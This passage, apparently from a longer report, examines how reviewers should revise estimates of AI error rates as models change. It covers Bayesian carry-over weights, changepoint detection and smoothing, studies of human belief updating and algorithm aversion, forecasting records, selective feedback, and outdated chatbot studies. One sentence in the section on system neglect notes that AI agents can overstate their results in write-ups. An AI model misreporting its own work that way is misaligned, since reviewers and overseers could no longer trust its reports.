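$$a^* = \frac{1}{1 + 2 n_0 D}, \qquad D = \theta_0 \ln\frac{\theta_0}{\theta} + (1-\theta_0)\ln\frac{1-\theta_0}{1-\theta}$$

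where $\theta_0$ is the old error rate and $\theta$ the new one. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two rates would predict the old results. It is zero if the rate hasn't moved, and then the best weight is 1.

For the reviewer's 40 old checks, a fall from 80% to 70% gives a best weight of about 0.33, so the old record is worth 13 new checks. A fall to 60% gives a weight of 0.12, so the record is worth about five. The actual fall to 20% gives a weight of about 0.015, so the record is worth less than one. The formula is an approximation that works best when the old data still carry substantial weight, so this last figure means little more than "almost nothing".

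However many old checks there are, they can never be worth more than $1/(2D)$ new ones. If the rate falls from 80% to 70%, this limit is about 19. A reviewer who had checked 4,000 old results would have a very precise estimate of a rate that no longer applied, and should trust it about as much as 19 checks of the new models.

Keeping old data at full weight after the rate changes can make forecasts much less accurate. In one of Reznik's exact calculations, a success rate moves from 30% to 50% after 1,000 old observations. Measured against a forecaster who knows the new rate, one who keeps the old data at full weight loses about 21 times as much accuracy over the next 4,096 observations as one who uses the best weight. Reznik also shows that doubling the best weight reduces accuracy very little, so a rough idea of how far the rate has moved is enough to choose the weight.

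The difficulty is that the reviewer is still trying to find out how large the change is. One option is to look at earlier, similar changes. If the true failure rate of OpenAI's single-query entries fell from 50% in June to 30% in October, as their scores suggest, a June record of any length would have been worth at most about six October checks. If the difference in scores was partly luck, the June record was worth more.

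Another option is to let the data determine the weight given to old data. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that, at least for normal data and for counts, the learned weight approaches 0 as data accumulate if the old and new data conflict, but does not converge to 1 if they agree. The method therefore discards some good evidence.

Whatever the method, the reviewer should choose it before seeing the new results. Otherwise, a sceptic can keep almost any opinion by deciding, after seeing four sound results, that old checks deserve full weight, and an enthusiast can do the same by dropping the old record after a good week. The FDA wants companies to specify their priors in advance for similar reasons.

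### An old record can also be too flattering

The same problem will arise when new models replace those with a 20% error rate. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied how much an old safety system's record reveals about a replacement that engineers believe to be better. If the old failure rate is known to be $p$, and an assessor has confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as $1 - (1-p)c$. With $p$ at 20% and 90% confidence, that is 28%. A reviewer who carried over the 20% would ignore the chance that an update had made something worse.

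Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor can become too optimistic by reusing their belief about the old system as the prior for the new one, even if they are certain that the new system is no worse.

Suppose a reviewer thinks an old system is equally likely to never err or to err 80% of the time. Five sound results in a row would practically rule out the 80% rate, because a system that bad would produce them only 0.03% of the time. Now suppose a new system is better and in the bad case errs only 20% of the time. A system with that error rate gets through five checks without a mistake 33% of the time, so five sound results leave a 25% chance of the bad case and an expected error rate of about 5%. A reviewer who reused the old belief would put the expected rate at 0.03%, overlooking that a short test is less likely to expose the better system's faults.

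### Testing for a sudden change

The carry-over weight is a compromise between keeping the old record and dropping it. When a new model generation arrives, a reviewer can instead compare the hypothesis that the old record still applies with the hypothesis that it doesn't, and use the new checks to judge between them.

Suppose the reviewer thinks that the new models either still err 80% of the time or now err 20% of the time. A sound result is four times as likely under the lower rate (80% against 20%), and a wrong result is four times as likely under the higher one. Five random checks with four sound and one wrong therefore favour the lower rate by

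$$\frac{0.8^4 \times 0.2}{0.2^4 \times 0.8} = 4^3 = 64 \text{ to } 1$$

If the reviewer had given a 10% chance that the error rate had fallen, the five results raise the odds of a fall from 1:9 to 64:9, or 88%. The expected error rate is then 27%. With the same five results, the beta-binomial model would give an estimate of 33/45, or 73%, with full weight on the old checks, and 47% even with a carry-over weight of 0.1.

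The test is unlikely to give a false alarm. If the models still err 80% of the time, the chance of four or more sound results in five is 0.7%, compared with 74% if the error rate has fallen to 20%. This calculation assumes that the five results are a random sample. Five results that a colleague forwarded because they were impressive would be much weaker evidence.

The 64 to 1 figure also depends on the reviewer having named the new rate in advance. If the reviewer thinks the rate may have changed but has no idea to what, they might treat every new rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The same five checks then favour a change by only about 14 to 1, because the results would be unlikely under many of those rates. A 10% chance of a change rises to 61%, and the expected error rate falls to 46%. This is a mixture prior, one of the methods in the FDA guidance. It combines the old record with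 a deliberately vague alternative, and the weight on the old record is the probability that it still applies. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes a version for clinical trials that uses the new data to update this weight, so the old record loses influence if the new results contradict it and keeps most of its influence if they agree.

The result also depends heavily on the initial chance given to a change. In the two-rate version, a reviewer who started at 1% would end at 39% after the same five checks, and one who started at 50% would end at 98%. A starting chance of 10% looks low for AI mathematics in late 2026, after the best scores had risen in two successive First Proof rounds. It might be reasonable for a minor update, or for a kind of research where earlier releases had made no difference.

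A reviewer often won't know when the models behind a stream of papers have changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that keeps a probability for every possible number of observations since the last change, and updates these probabilities after each observation. For each possibility, the method predicts the next observation using only the data since the supposed change, and raises that possibility's probability if the prediction is good. If recent data fit a new rate much better than the old one, the probability shifts to a recent change and the older data drop out of the estimate.

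The user has to say in advance how often changes happen. Adams and MacKay assumed an average of 250 trading days between changes for stock returns, and 1,000 weeks for the rate of fatal mining explosions. In the two-rate example, a reviewer who expects a change about once in 20 checks would think the rate had probably fallen after two sound results in a row. A reviewer who expects one in 1,000 checks would need five in a row. The first reviewer will raise many more false alarms, because at an 80% error rate two sound results in a row occur by luck about once in 25 tries, and five in a row about once in 3,000.

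### When the rate falls steadily

Error rates may also fall a little every month, as companies update their models and more authors switch to better ones. Discounting the old record once is right after a single change, but if the rate keeps drifting, the newer data will need discounting too, because this month's checks will be out of date next year. Reznik notes this limit of the formula for the best weight.

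Exponential smoothing does this. Each month the reviewer moves the estimate a fixed fraction $g$, the gain, of the way towards that month's error rate:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + g\,(r_t - s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the estimate and $r_t$ is the error rate among that month's checks. If the number of checks is the same every month, this is equivalent to applying a carry-over weight of $1-g$ to the whole record each month. With a gain of 0.1, last month's checks keep 90% of their weight, those from the month before keep 81%, and so on.

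The estimate still trails a steady fall. Suppose the rate drops by $c$ points a month, and let $e_t$ be the number of points by which the estimate exceeds the true rate. Ignoring chance variation, the rule above gives

$$e_t = (1-g)(e_{t-1} + c)$$

The gap stops growing when $e_t = e_{t-1}$, which happens at

$$e = \frac{1-g}{g}\,c$$

The estimate ends up $(1-g)/g$ months behind the true rate, where $g$ is the gain. At a gain of 0.1 the lag is nine months, so if the rate falls by 3 points a month, the estimate ends up 27 points too high. The gap takes time to build up. If a reviewer's estimate was right when the rate was 80%, it would be 19 points too high after a year. After 20 months the true rate would be 20%, and the reviewer would still estimate it at 44%.

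A higher gain shortens the lag but lets more chance variation into the estimate. The last column of this table assumes ten checks a month and a true error rate near 50%.

| Gain | Months behind | Points too high, if the rate falls 3 points a month | Typical error from chance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 27 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

At this pace of improvement, a gain of 0.1 is clearly too low. If the error rate were stable, 0.1 would be the best of the three gains, because only the last column would matter.

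A reviewer who averaged all past checks equally would do even worse. If they made the same number of checks every month while the error rate fell steadily from 80% to 20%, their final estimate would be 50%, and the gap between their estimate and the true rate would keep widening as long as the rate kept falling. They could correct for the lag by projecting the trend forward, but they would then become too optimistic as soon as progress slowed.

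### Judging a reviewer who revises slowly

Two reviewers saw the same five checks of the new models, four of them sound, and both followed Bayes' rule correctly. Only their starting assumptions differed. The first assumed that old and new models share a single error rate, and put the new models' rate at 73%. The second allowed a 10% chance that the rate had dropped to 20%, and put it at 27%.

Under the standard rule, a reviewer with long experience who believes the error rate is stable should revise their estimate only slightly, so a small revision doesn't by itself show stubbornness or prejudice against AI. The belief that the rate is stable may come from decades of refereeing human papers, whose error rate probably changes little from year to year. If that belief is wrong, more careful arithmetic won't help, and a few more good results won't help much. Showing the reviewer that the rate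 has changed before, and by how much, would be more useful.

Assuming a stable error rate can also be more accurate than it seems. If 70% of the AI papers a journal receives still come from systems that err 80% of the time, and the rest come from systems that err 20% of the time, the error rate for the whole pool has fallen only to 62%. A referee who can't tell the systems apart and still expects about 70% of AI papers to be wrong is much closer to that figure than a colleague who has read about the best models and expects 20%.

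The assumption that old and new AI systems are the same is harder to defend when a reviewer knows that a paper came from a new system, has seen that system's results, and still gives full weight to its predecessors' failures. The reviewer may have a good reason, for instance that the results concern proofs and the paper reports an experiment. Without such a reason, the reviewer is wrong to treat the systems as the same, even if the rest of the reasoning is correct.

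## How fast people revise their beliefs about AI

When people get new evidence, they usually change their minds in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this conservatism. Ward Edwards described a typical experiment in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, replacing each one. Eight are red. Most people estimate a 70% to 80% chance that this is the mostly red bag. The correct figure, by Bayes' rule, is 97%. Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should have.

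People can also revise too much. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, recount how Griffin and Tversky reconciled the two findings in 1992: people react to how striking the evidence looks and pay too little attention to how much of it there is. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Four heads in five flips favour a bias towards heads by about 13 to 1. A run of 32 heads in 60 flips favours it by about 30 to 1, because the odds depend only on the gap between heads and tails, which is three in the first case and four in the second. People tend to find the four out of five more convincing. Similarly, one invented reference may influence a referee more than a year of correct but unremarkable proofs.

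### Which mistake a new model generation invites

Massey and Wu extended this idea to situations that can change. Their participants watched a computer draw red and blue balls from an urn that was mostly red. Before each draw, the computer had a fixed chance of switching permanently to an urn that was mostly blue. Participants knew that chance and the contents of both urns, and in two of the three experiments they estimated the probability that the switch had already happened.

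How much a single blue ball should matter depends on how strongly each urn favours its main colour and how likely a switch is. If each urn holds 60% of its main colour and the chance of a switch is 2% per draw, a blue ball on the first draw raises the probability of a switch to only 3%. If each urn holds 90% of its main colour and the chance of a switch is 20% per draw, the same ball raises it to 69%. A person who looks mainly at the ball and answers 30% both times overreacts when the draws are noisy and switches are rare, and underreacts when the draws are informative and switches are common.

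All three experiments produced this pattern, which Massey and Wu call system neglect. They also mention two companies that misjudged a change, though they warn against reading much into such stories. Schwinn, then a leading American bicycle maker, took the mountain bike for a fad in the late 1970s. Xerox moved significant resources in the late 1980s to an X-ray method of making chips that never became dominant.

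AI mathematics in 2026 looks like the unstable setting with clear signals, where people revise their beliefs too little. The best First Proof score rose from two to six and then to nine within eight months, and a computer-checked proof leaves hardly any doubt that the result is right. Open-ended experiments are closer to the setting with noisy signals, because agents can overstate their results in write-ups and there is much less evidence that the error rate has fallen. The same reviewer could therefore be too slow to trust AI proofs and too quick to trust an agent's account of its own experiment.

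This prediction is about relative reactions, so system neglect is compatible with people underreacting everywhere, as long as they underreact most where change is frequent and signals are clear. Reviewers face a harder task than the participants did, because nobody tells them how often AI systems change or how informative a single paper is.

### Steps about half as large as they should be

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (February 2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured how people revise their beliefs about a particular AI system. In their experiment, 240 American adults worked with an AI assistant on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. For each question,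 participants decided whether to use the AI's answer or give their own. They then saw the correct answer and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

To judge these reports, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held their starting belief, so before each task they asked participants what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 50% and expects to move to 55% after a correct answer gives their starting belief the weight of nine earlier observations. Bayes' rule then determines how far that person's belief should move after every later answer.

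The researchers compared the actual change in each report with the change that Bayes' rule required, and fitted a straight line through the results. A slope of 1 means that people move as far as the rule requires, and a slope of 0 means that the evidence makes no difference. The slope was 0.52 in the strictest analysis and 0.47 to 0.49 in the others. When the rule required a change of 10 points, reports moved by about five on average. The required change was based largely on the participants' own predictions, so they moved less than they had said they would.

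Reviewers who revise their beliefs half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes after each result take more than twice as long to learn. Suppose a reviewer believes the error rate is 80% when it is now 20%, and the reviewer's past experience counts as four checks. Under Bayes' rule, four typical new results would bring the estimate down to 50%. With each revision half as large, reaching 50% would take about 13 results.

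Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A participant who finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI started the next one 3 to 4 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were using the same assistant but didn't know that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task, so some carry-over was reasonable. In research review, the same habit could lead a referee who has caught an AI's bad references to doubt its mathematics too, though AI's referencing and mathematics have improved at different speeds.

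### Reports that did not move at all

Revisions could average half-size because everyone revises a little, or because some people revise fully while others don't revise at all. In August, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the same data to distinguish these possibilities. They found that 67.3% of reports did not change at all after feedback and 76.4% changed by less than five points. They then recalculated the slope for smaller and smaller parts of the data.

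| Reports included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reports in the comparison | 0.494 | 0.405–0.586 |
| Leaving out sequences best described as never changing | 0.682 | 0.590–0.792 |
| Only sequences with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617–0.835 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831–1.081 |

When people changed their reports, they moved about as far as Bayes' rule required. But selecting only the reports that moved removes the weakest responses, so the slope was bound to rise, and it doesn't show that people were reasoning well on those occasions. Biswas and colleagues present the slope of 0.949 as a description of the data, not a measure of how people learn.

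They also warn that a participant's belief may change even when the reported number doesn't. A participant whose belief slips from 60% to 58% may leave the slider at 60 because the difference seems too small to bother with. Others may round to familiar numbers or get tired of answering. The experiment can't distinguish these participants from those who ignored the feedback.

But rounding probably doesn't explain everything. Small hidden changes should eventually add up to a visible one, yet an unchanging belief best described 233 of the 656 ten-question sequences that the researchers classified. That label is uncertain, because in simulations their method recognised a truly unchanging sequence only 60% of the time. Participants who never changed their estimate in all 30 questions were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. Those who changed it at least once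 cut their average error from 30.5 points to 21.1.

Participants who did not change their reports had received feedback no less surprising than the others had, and neither AI literacy nor general trust in automation predicted which sequences of reports would stay the same. But participants were more likely to change a report when the AI's performance was further from what they expected. A reviewer who expects AI proofs to be wrong should therefore be more likely to revise that belief after a correct one, provided the reviewer learns that it was correct.

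Participants in this experiment always saw the right answer within moments of making their choice, while a referee may wait years to find out whether a rejected paper was sound. The AI's accuracy also stayed fixed within each task. Both conditions made learning easier than it is in research review, so half-sized steps may be an optimistic estimate for reviewers.

### Being told how accurate the AI is

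Telling people how reliable an AI currently is should be quicker than letting them find out for themselves. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested this in July in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means the unexplained method behind the AI's advice. The researchers showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then recommended "over" or "under", and participants could revise their answers. The researchers told half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and reminded them in every round how often it was right about people over 21 and about people under 21.

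At the end, the informed group estimated the AI's accuracy at 68.2% on average and the uninformed group at 67.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true figure was 76.3%. The information had more effect on narrower questions. It raised the estimated accuracy of an "over 21" recommendation by 5.8 points and that of an "under 21" recommendation by 3.9 points, though the second increase could be due to chance.

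The average estimates understate how much people learned. Informed participants missed the true accuracy by 13.8 points on average, and uninformed participants by 18.4. Some people started too high and others too low, so the information could bring both closer to the truth while barely changing the group's mean. The uninformed group's mean was also only about nine points too low, which left little room for a large correction. A group of reviewers whose estimates were off by 50 points might revise them much more. Kovach and colleagues asked about accuracy in an unpaid survey after 160 rounds, so the answers may partly reflect what people remembered.

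The information made no measurable difference to how well participants used the advice. Across both groups, participants were right 61.8% of the time before they saw the AI's recommendation and 66.2% afterwards. They would have reached 76.3% by copying the AI every time. People can't tell from a system's overall accuracy when to overrule their own impression of a particular face, and the same is presumably true of a particular proof.

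Here too, participants revised their estimates more when the AI's answer surprised them. When they were at least 90% sure that a person was under 21 and the AI disagreed, they raised their estimate for "over 21" by 29 points on average. When they leaned only slightly towards "under" and the AI disagreed, they raised it by about eight. When the AI agreed with a confident judgement, their estimates hardly changed. These beliefs were about a face, not the AI, but the results suggest that firm opinions can shift a long way when advice contradicts them.

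### When the system changes

The AI stayed the same throughout both of those experiments. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) changed the AI halfway through. Paid online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label would have earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which kinds of object Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

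After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a new version that made errors only on objects the old version had also got wrong, and their scores improved. Others got a version that made new errors on objects where Marvin had been reliable. These workers did worse than people whose Marvin had never improved, because they kept trusting it on those objects until they learned its new weaknesses.

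Better systems often make new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. In six such comparisons, the second model scored higher overall but kept only 40% to 76% of the first model's correct answers.

A reviewer's knowledge of what kinds of errors AI makes can go out of date, as can their estimate of how often it makes them. A referee who correctly lowered their estimate of the error rate after February, but still checked mainly for invented papers, would have missed the rushed key steps that First Proof's referees found in June. Hatherley describes a related problem, "update opacity", in which users can't tell how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. They then can't work out which parts of their experience still apply.

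### Whether people believe that AI can improve

People may be slow to revise their beliefs about AI partly because they think machines don't learn from their mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who named algorithm aversion, listed this belief among the explanations earlier writers had offered for it. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is better. Some researchers use the term for a general reluctance to rely on algorithms, and others only for the loss of trust after people see an algorithm make an error.

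Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested both meanings with 452 people who had to forecast the number of calls to a call centre. Participants first made their own estimate, then saw an adviser's estimate and revised their own. The weight they put on the advice is

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{adviser's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

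A weight of 0 means ignoring the adviser, and a weight of 1 means adopting its figure. The researchers measured the weight on a final forecast that determined the participants' bonus. Some participants had watched the adviser make eight practice forecasts, and others had seen none of its forecasts.

| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen to err, no improvement | Seen to err, improving |
|---|---|---|---|
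| Software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Human expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

People relied on the software much less after seeing it err, but most of that reliance returned when they saw it improve. They had no general dislike of software. Over the eight practice rounds, the improving software had a higher average error than the software that did not improve (6.3% against 5.5%), but by the last round the two were equally accurate. Someone judging by the average would have preferred the software that did not improve, so participants seem to have paid attention to the trend. That was sensible, since an adviser whose error has fallen from 12% to under 5% may well do better next time.

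In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoided algorithms partly because they assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, a study of 905 participants, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) found that the preference for humans over AI shrank when both were improving, in tattoo design as well as in law, logistics and sales.

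*Preventing algorithm aversion*, a 2025 paper on five paid studies with 1,167 participants, reports that people used algorithms more when the algorithms were labeled as "learning." This should worry anyone who wants trust to follow accuracy, because a label is much weaker evidence than a record of falling errors, and an AI company could attach the same label to a system that had stopped improving.

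These experiments mostly asked people to decide whether to take advice, whereas a reviewer judges a finished piece of work. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) came closer to reviewing by asking participants to evaluate answers to economics questions and varying what they were told about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. We therefore can't assume that reviewers are averse to algorithms, and a reviewer who marks AI work down may have some other reason.

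### Assuming that every update is an improvement

People can also give a new version too much credit. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 participants correct the moves of an AI agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent changed its behaviour, and most participants watched the old and new versions side by side before choosing one. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

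Even so, participants often chose the new version when it was worse. When they had seen both versions only on the grid where they had given their corrections, they made the right choice about harmful updates 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. When the researchers picked a grid on which the two versions differed most, this rose to 72.7%. It was reasonable to expect improvement, since 65% of updates in a comparison group improved the agent's overall performance, but participants were wrong to keep expecting it when the update had done harm.

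This result seems inconsistent with people clinging to old beliefs, but the circumstances were different. Solomon and colleagues told participants about each update, which the participants' own corrections had shaped, and this may have made them hopeful. A referee who receives a paper labelled "AI" often doesn't know which model wrote it, or that the model is new. Naming the model would help, though some referees would probably then trust a new release before they had evidence that it was reliable.

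A reviewer with an outdated belief about AI reliability learns little from seeing an old and a new model both succeed at an easy problem. A problem that the old model failed and the new one solved would be more persuasive, but the reviewer also needs to see a problem that the new model fails, or they will come away too optimistic.

### Researchers who use AI more and worry about it more

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. The *ExplanAItions* surveys by Wiley, the academic publisher, give some idea of how working researchers' views have changed. The share concerned about AI's inaccuracies and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) rose from 51% in 2024 to 64% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who used AI rose from 57% to 84%.

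Concern could have risen because researchers were too optimistic at first. People who had mostly read about AI in 2024 may have tried it on their own work by 2025 and found mistakes they had not expected. Consistent with this, Wiley also found that researchers in 2024 thought AI already outperformed people at more than half of the tasks on its list, but in 2025 they thought so for less than a third.

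Alternatively, researchers may have become more concerned about AI reliability while the models became more accurate. Heavier use could produce this even if nobody reasoned badly. A researcher might ask an AI ten questions a month and get two wrong answers. A year later the error rate has halved, but the researcher now asks 40 questions a month and gets four wrong answers, twice as many as before. Someone who remembers the number of wrong answers but not the number of questions will conclude that the problem has got worse.

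Wiley's figures can't settle the matter because they measure concern rather than estimates of error rates. A researcher may believe that hallucinations are becoming rarer but worry more about them because more colleagues now rely on AI for important work. The mix of people also changed as AI use spread, and newcomers may have been more cautious than early enthusiasts.

The correction of early optimism seems to explain 2025 better than a growing number of remembered errors does, because it better accounts for the drop in the number of tasks at which researchers rated AI above people. Concern about false citations in 2025 was also reasonable and not outdated, since AI proofs still often had missing or wrong references in June 2026. A researcher who had that concern might still hold an outdated belief about the proofs themselves if they have not looked again since.

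A better survey would ask the same researchers every year what share of AI results of a specified kind they expect to be wrong. Comparing their answers with measured error rates would show any lag in their beliefs, in percentage points.

### Forecasts as a dated record

Forecasters put a number and a date on what they expect from AI, so anyone can later check how wrong they were and how they responded. In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid the forecasting company Hypermind to have professional forecasters predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. He reported on the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) and *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023).

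For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected a score of about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the score was 68%. The best MATH score was about 7% when they started, so they expected progress but greatly underestimated its speed.

Steinhardt, whose expectations had also been too low, then published personal forecasts for June 2023. These were well calibrated, as were those of the forecasting site Metaculus. The Hypermind forecasters, who had made their predictions in 2021, did worst. Steinhardt had the first year's results to learn from and they did not, so the difference in accuracy reflects the value of recent evidence more than anyone's skill. Steinhardt's improvement also shows that a person who checks forecasts against results can correct a mistaken assumption about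 the pace of change within a year.

Specialists have made the same kind of error. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One such miss can't prove that a forecaster was badly calibrated, since events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen.

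The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same group of experts about AI. This removes a weakness of Wiley's surveys, because a change in the panel's average answer most likely means that individual experts changed their minds, not that different people replied.

Experts can revise their forecasts sharply in either direction. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, pushed back its forecasts for the full automation of coding by several years. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier. All the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless a deliberate slowdown prevents it. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest timeline had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their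 main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

Nobody can tell whether that revision was the right size until the forecast resolves. By the standard of Massey and Wu's experiments, it could be a proper response to a clear signal in a fast-changing field, or an overreaction to a noisy estimate from a single company. Steinhardt's contests are more informative because their questions resolved within a year or two.

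Even perfect benchmark forecasts would not give reviewers the error rate of the work they receive, because the forecasts concern the best score that any system achieves. Forecasters are also unusual in that they volunteer or are paid to follow the field, and they find out when they are wrong. Their records show that informed people often underestimated AI progress and that some of them corrected this quickly. Reviewers who follow the field less closely and seldom learn how the papers they rejected turned out have less chance to correct their beliefs.

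## Why corrective evidence fails to reach reviewers, and how sampling supplies it

Reviewers seldom learn how the work they rejected turned out. If they also use a low opinion of AI research to decide what to read, that opinion can outlast any improvement in the systems.

### Learning only from what one reads

Suppose reading takes so long that a reviewer opens a submission only if it has at least a 30% chance of being sound. The reviewer expects 20% of AI results to be sound, so they read no AI submissions. If a new model generation then raises the share of sound results to 80%, or even 99%, the reviewer continues to expect 20% because they never read any of the new results.

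This is selective feedback, meaning the reviewer learns only from work they chose to examine. Giving old checks less weight doesn't help, because it only makes new checks count for more, and this reviewer has none.

Reviewers who trust AI results too much tend to discover their mistake. Suppose a reviewer expects 80% of AI results to be sound when only 20% are, and gives that expectation the weight of four past checks. This reviewer reads everything, and most of it is wrong. After about 20 typical results, their estimate falls below 30% and they stop reading. They have lost time and may have accepted some flawed work, but seeing the failures corrected their estimate. The sceptic gets no such correction because they never see the successes.

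Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. They show that people and organisations that repeat what worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially new and risky ones. The learning process can produce this behaviour without any dislike of risk or change, though observers often attribute it to one.

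Bad luck alone can stop a reviewer from reading the papers that would correct a low estimate of AI reliability. Suppose a reviewer new to AI research expects 35% of results to be sound and gives this estimate the weight of four checked results. If the first paper they read is wrong, their estimate falls to 28% and they stop reading. Even when 80% of results are sound, this happens to one such reviewer in five. Nearly all of the others read on and end up close to 80%. The group's average estimate then settles at about 70%, even though every reviewer followed Bayes' rule.

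Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument from people who stop sampling what they think is worse to people who merely sample less of it. Imagine that 60% of AI results are sound and that two reviewers have each checked ten. One found eight sound and the other found four. The optimist then checks 30 more and the pessimist checks two. If the new results are typical, the optimist's estimate falls from 80% to 65%, close to the truth, but the pessimist's rises only from 40% to 43%. The average of their estimates was correct before the extra checks and is now about six points too low.

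### The same pattern in hiring

Employers face a similar problem, because they learn how productive workers are mostly from the people they hire. *Endogenous learning, persistent employer biases, and discrimination* (Lepage) models an employer who hires from a group only while their opinion of its productivity stays above a cutoff, much like the reviewer's 30% rule. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) reports results from an experimental labour market that supported the model's main predictions. Employers who overestimate a group hire more of its members and discover their mistake, while those who underestimate it hire too few to correct their opinion.

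Benson and Lepage (2025) studied managers at a large US retailer and found that chance experiences with new workers influenced the race of the people they hired later. Early bad experiences with Black workers led to especially large and lasting declines in a manager's hiring of Black workers.

A reviewer of AI research can get stuck with a wrong belief more easily than these managers, because even an accurate belief about AI can go out of date. The managers judge groups whose average productivity stays the same, so they form a wrong belief only after a misleading early experience.

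A reviewer who reads no AI submissions can still learn how reliable AI is from other people's tests or from using it themselves, but both sources tend to be out of date.

### Studies of models that companies have already replaced

Published studies of AI reliability often describe models that few people still use. A well-known example is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, which tested 1,298 British adults on medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Those with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than those without one.

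OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bean and colleagues had a first version of the paper in April 2025. *Nature Medicine* received it on May 4, accepted it on October 22 and put it online on February 9, 2026. Journal review and production took nine months, and the paper appeared 21 months after the model's release. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* pointed out that OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 by then. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

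News coverage adds to the delay and often omits the model's name. The Star's headline, *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), used the present tense a month after the study was published. A reader who applied it to the chatbots of March 2026 would have been relying on evidence about models nearly two years old.

But the age of the models doesn't make the whole study obsolete. When the researchers gave the scenarios to the models without a human user, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. A model with more medical knowledge could have improved on that by only about five percentage points. Most of the trouble arose in the exchange between the user and the chatbot. As the senior author, Adam Mahdi, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, "people struggle to get useful advice from it".

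In the study, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because users left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them the opening message was incomplete, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Newer models may do better. OpenAI stated that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, according to gutsandgrowth's *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows* (2026), a medical blog post quoting the New York Times.

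The larger loss came afterwards, when participants often left the right condition out of their answers even though the chatbot had mentioned it. Only 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, and participants did hardly better than that when choosing among them. More follow-up questions wouldn't necessarily help with this, so the finding could well hold for later models. Only a new test with human users would establish that.

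Other results in the same paper probably aged faster. On their own, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement. Anyone can easily repeat that test by giving the scenarios to a new model. Repeating the test with human users takes over a thousand people, but its results seem less likely to be out of date.

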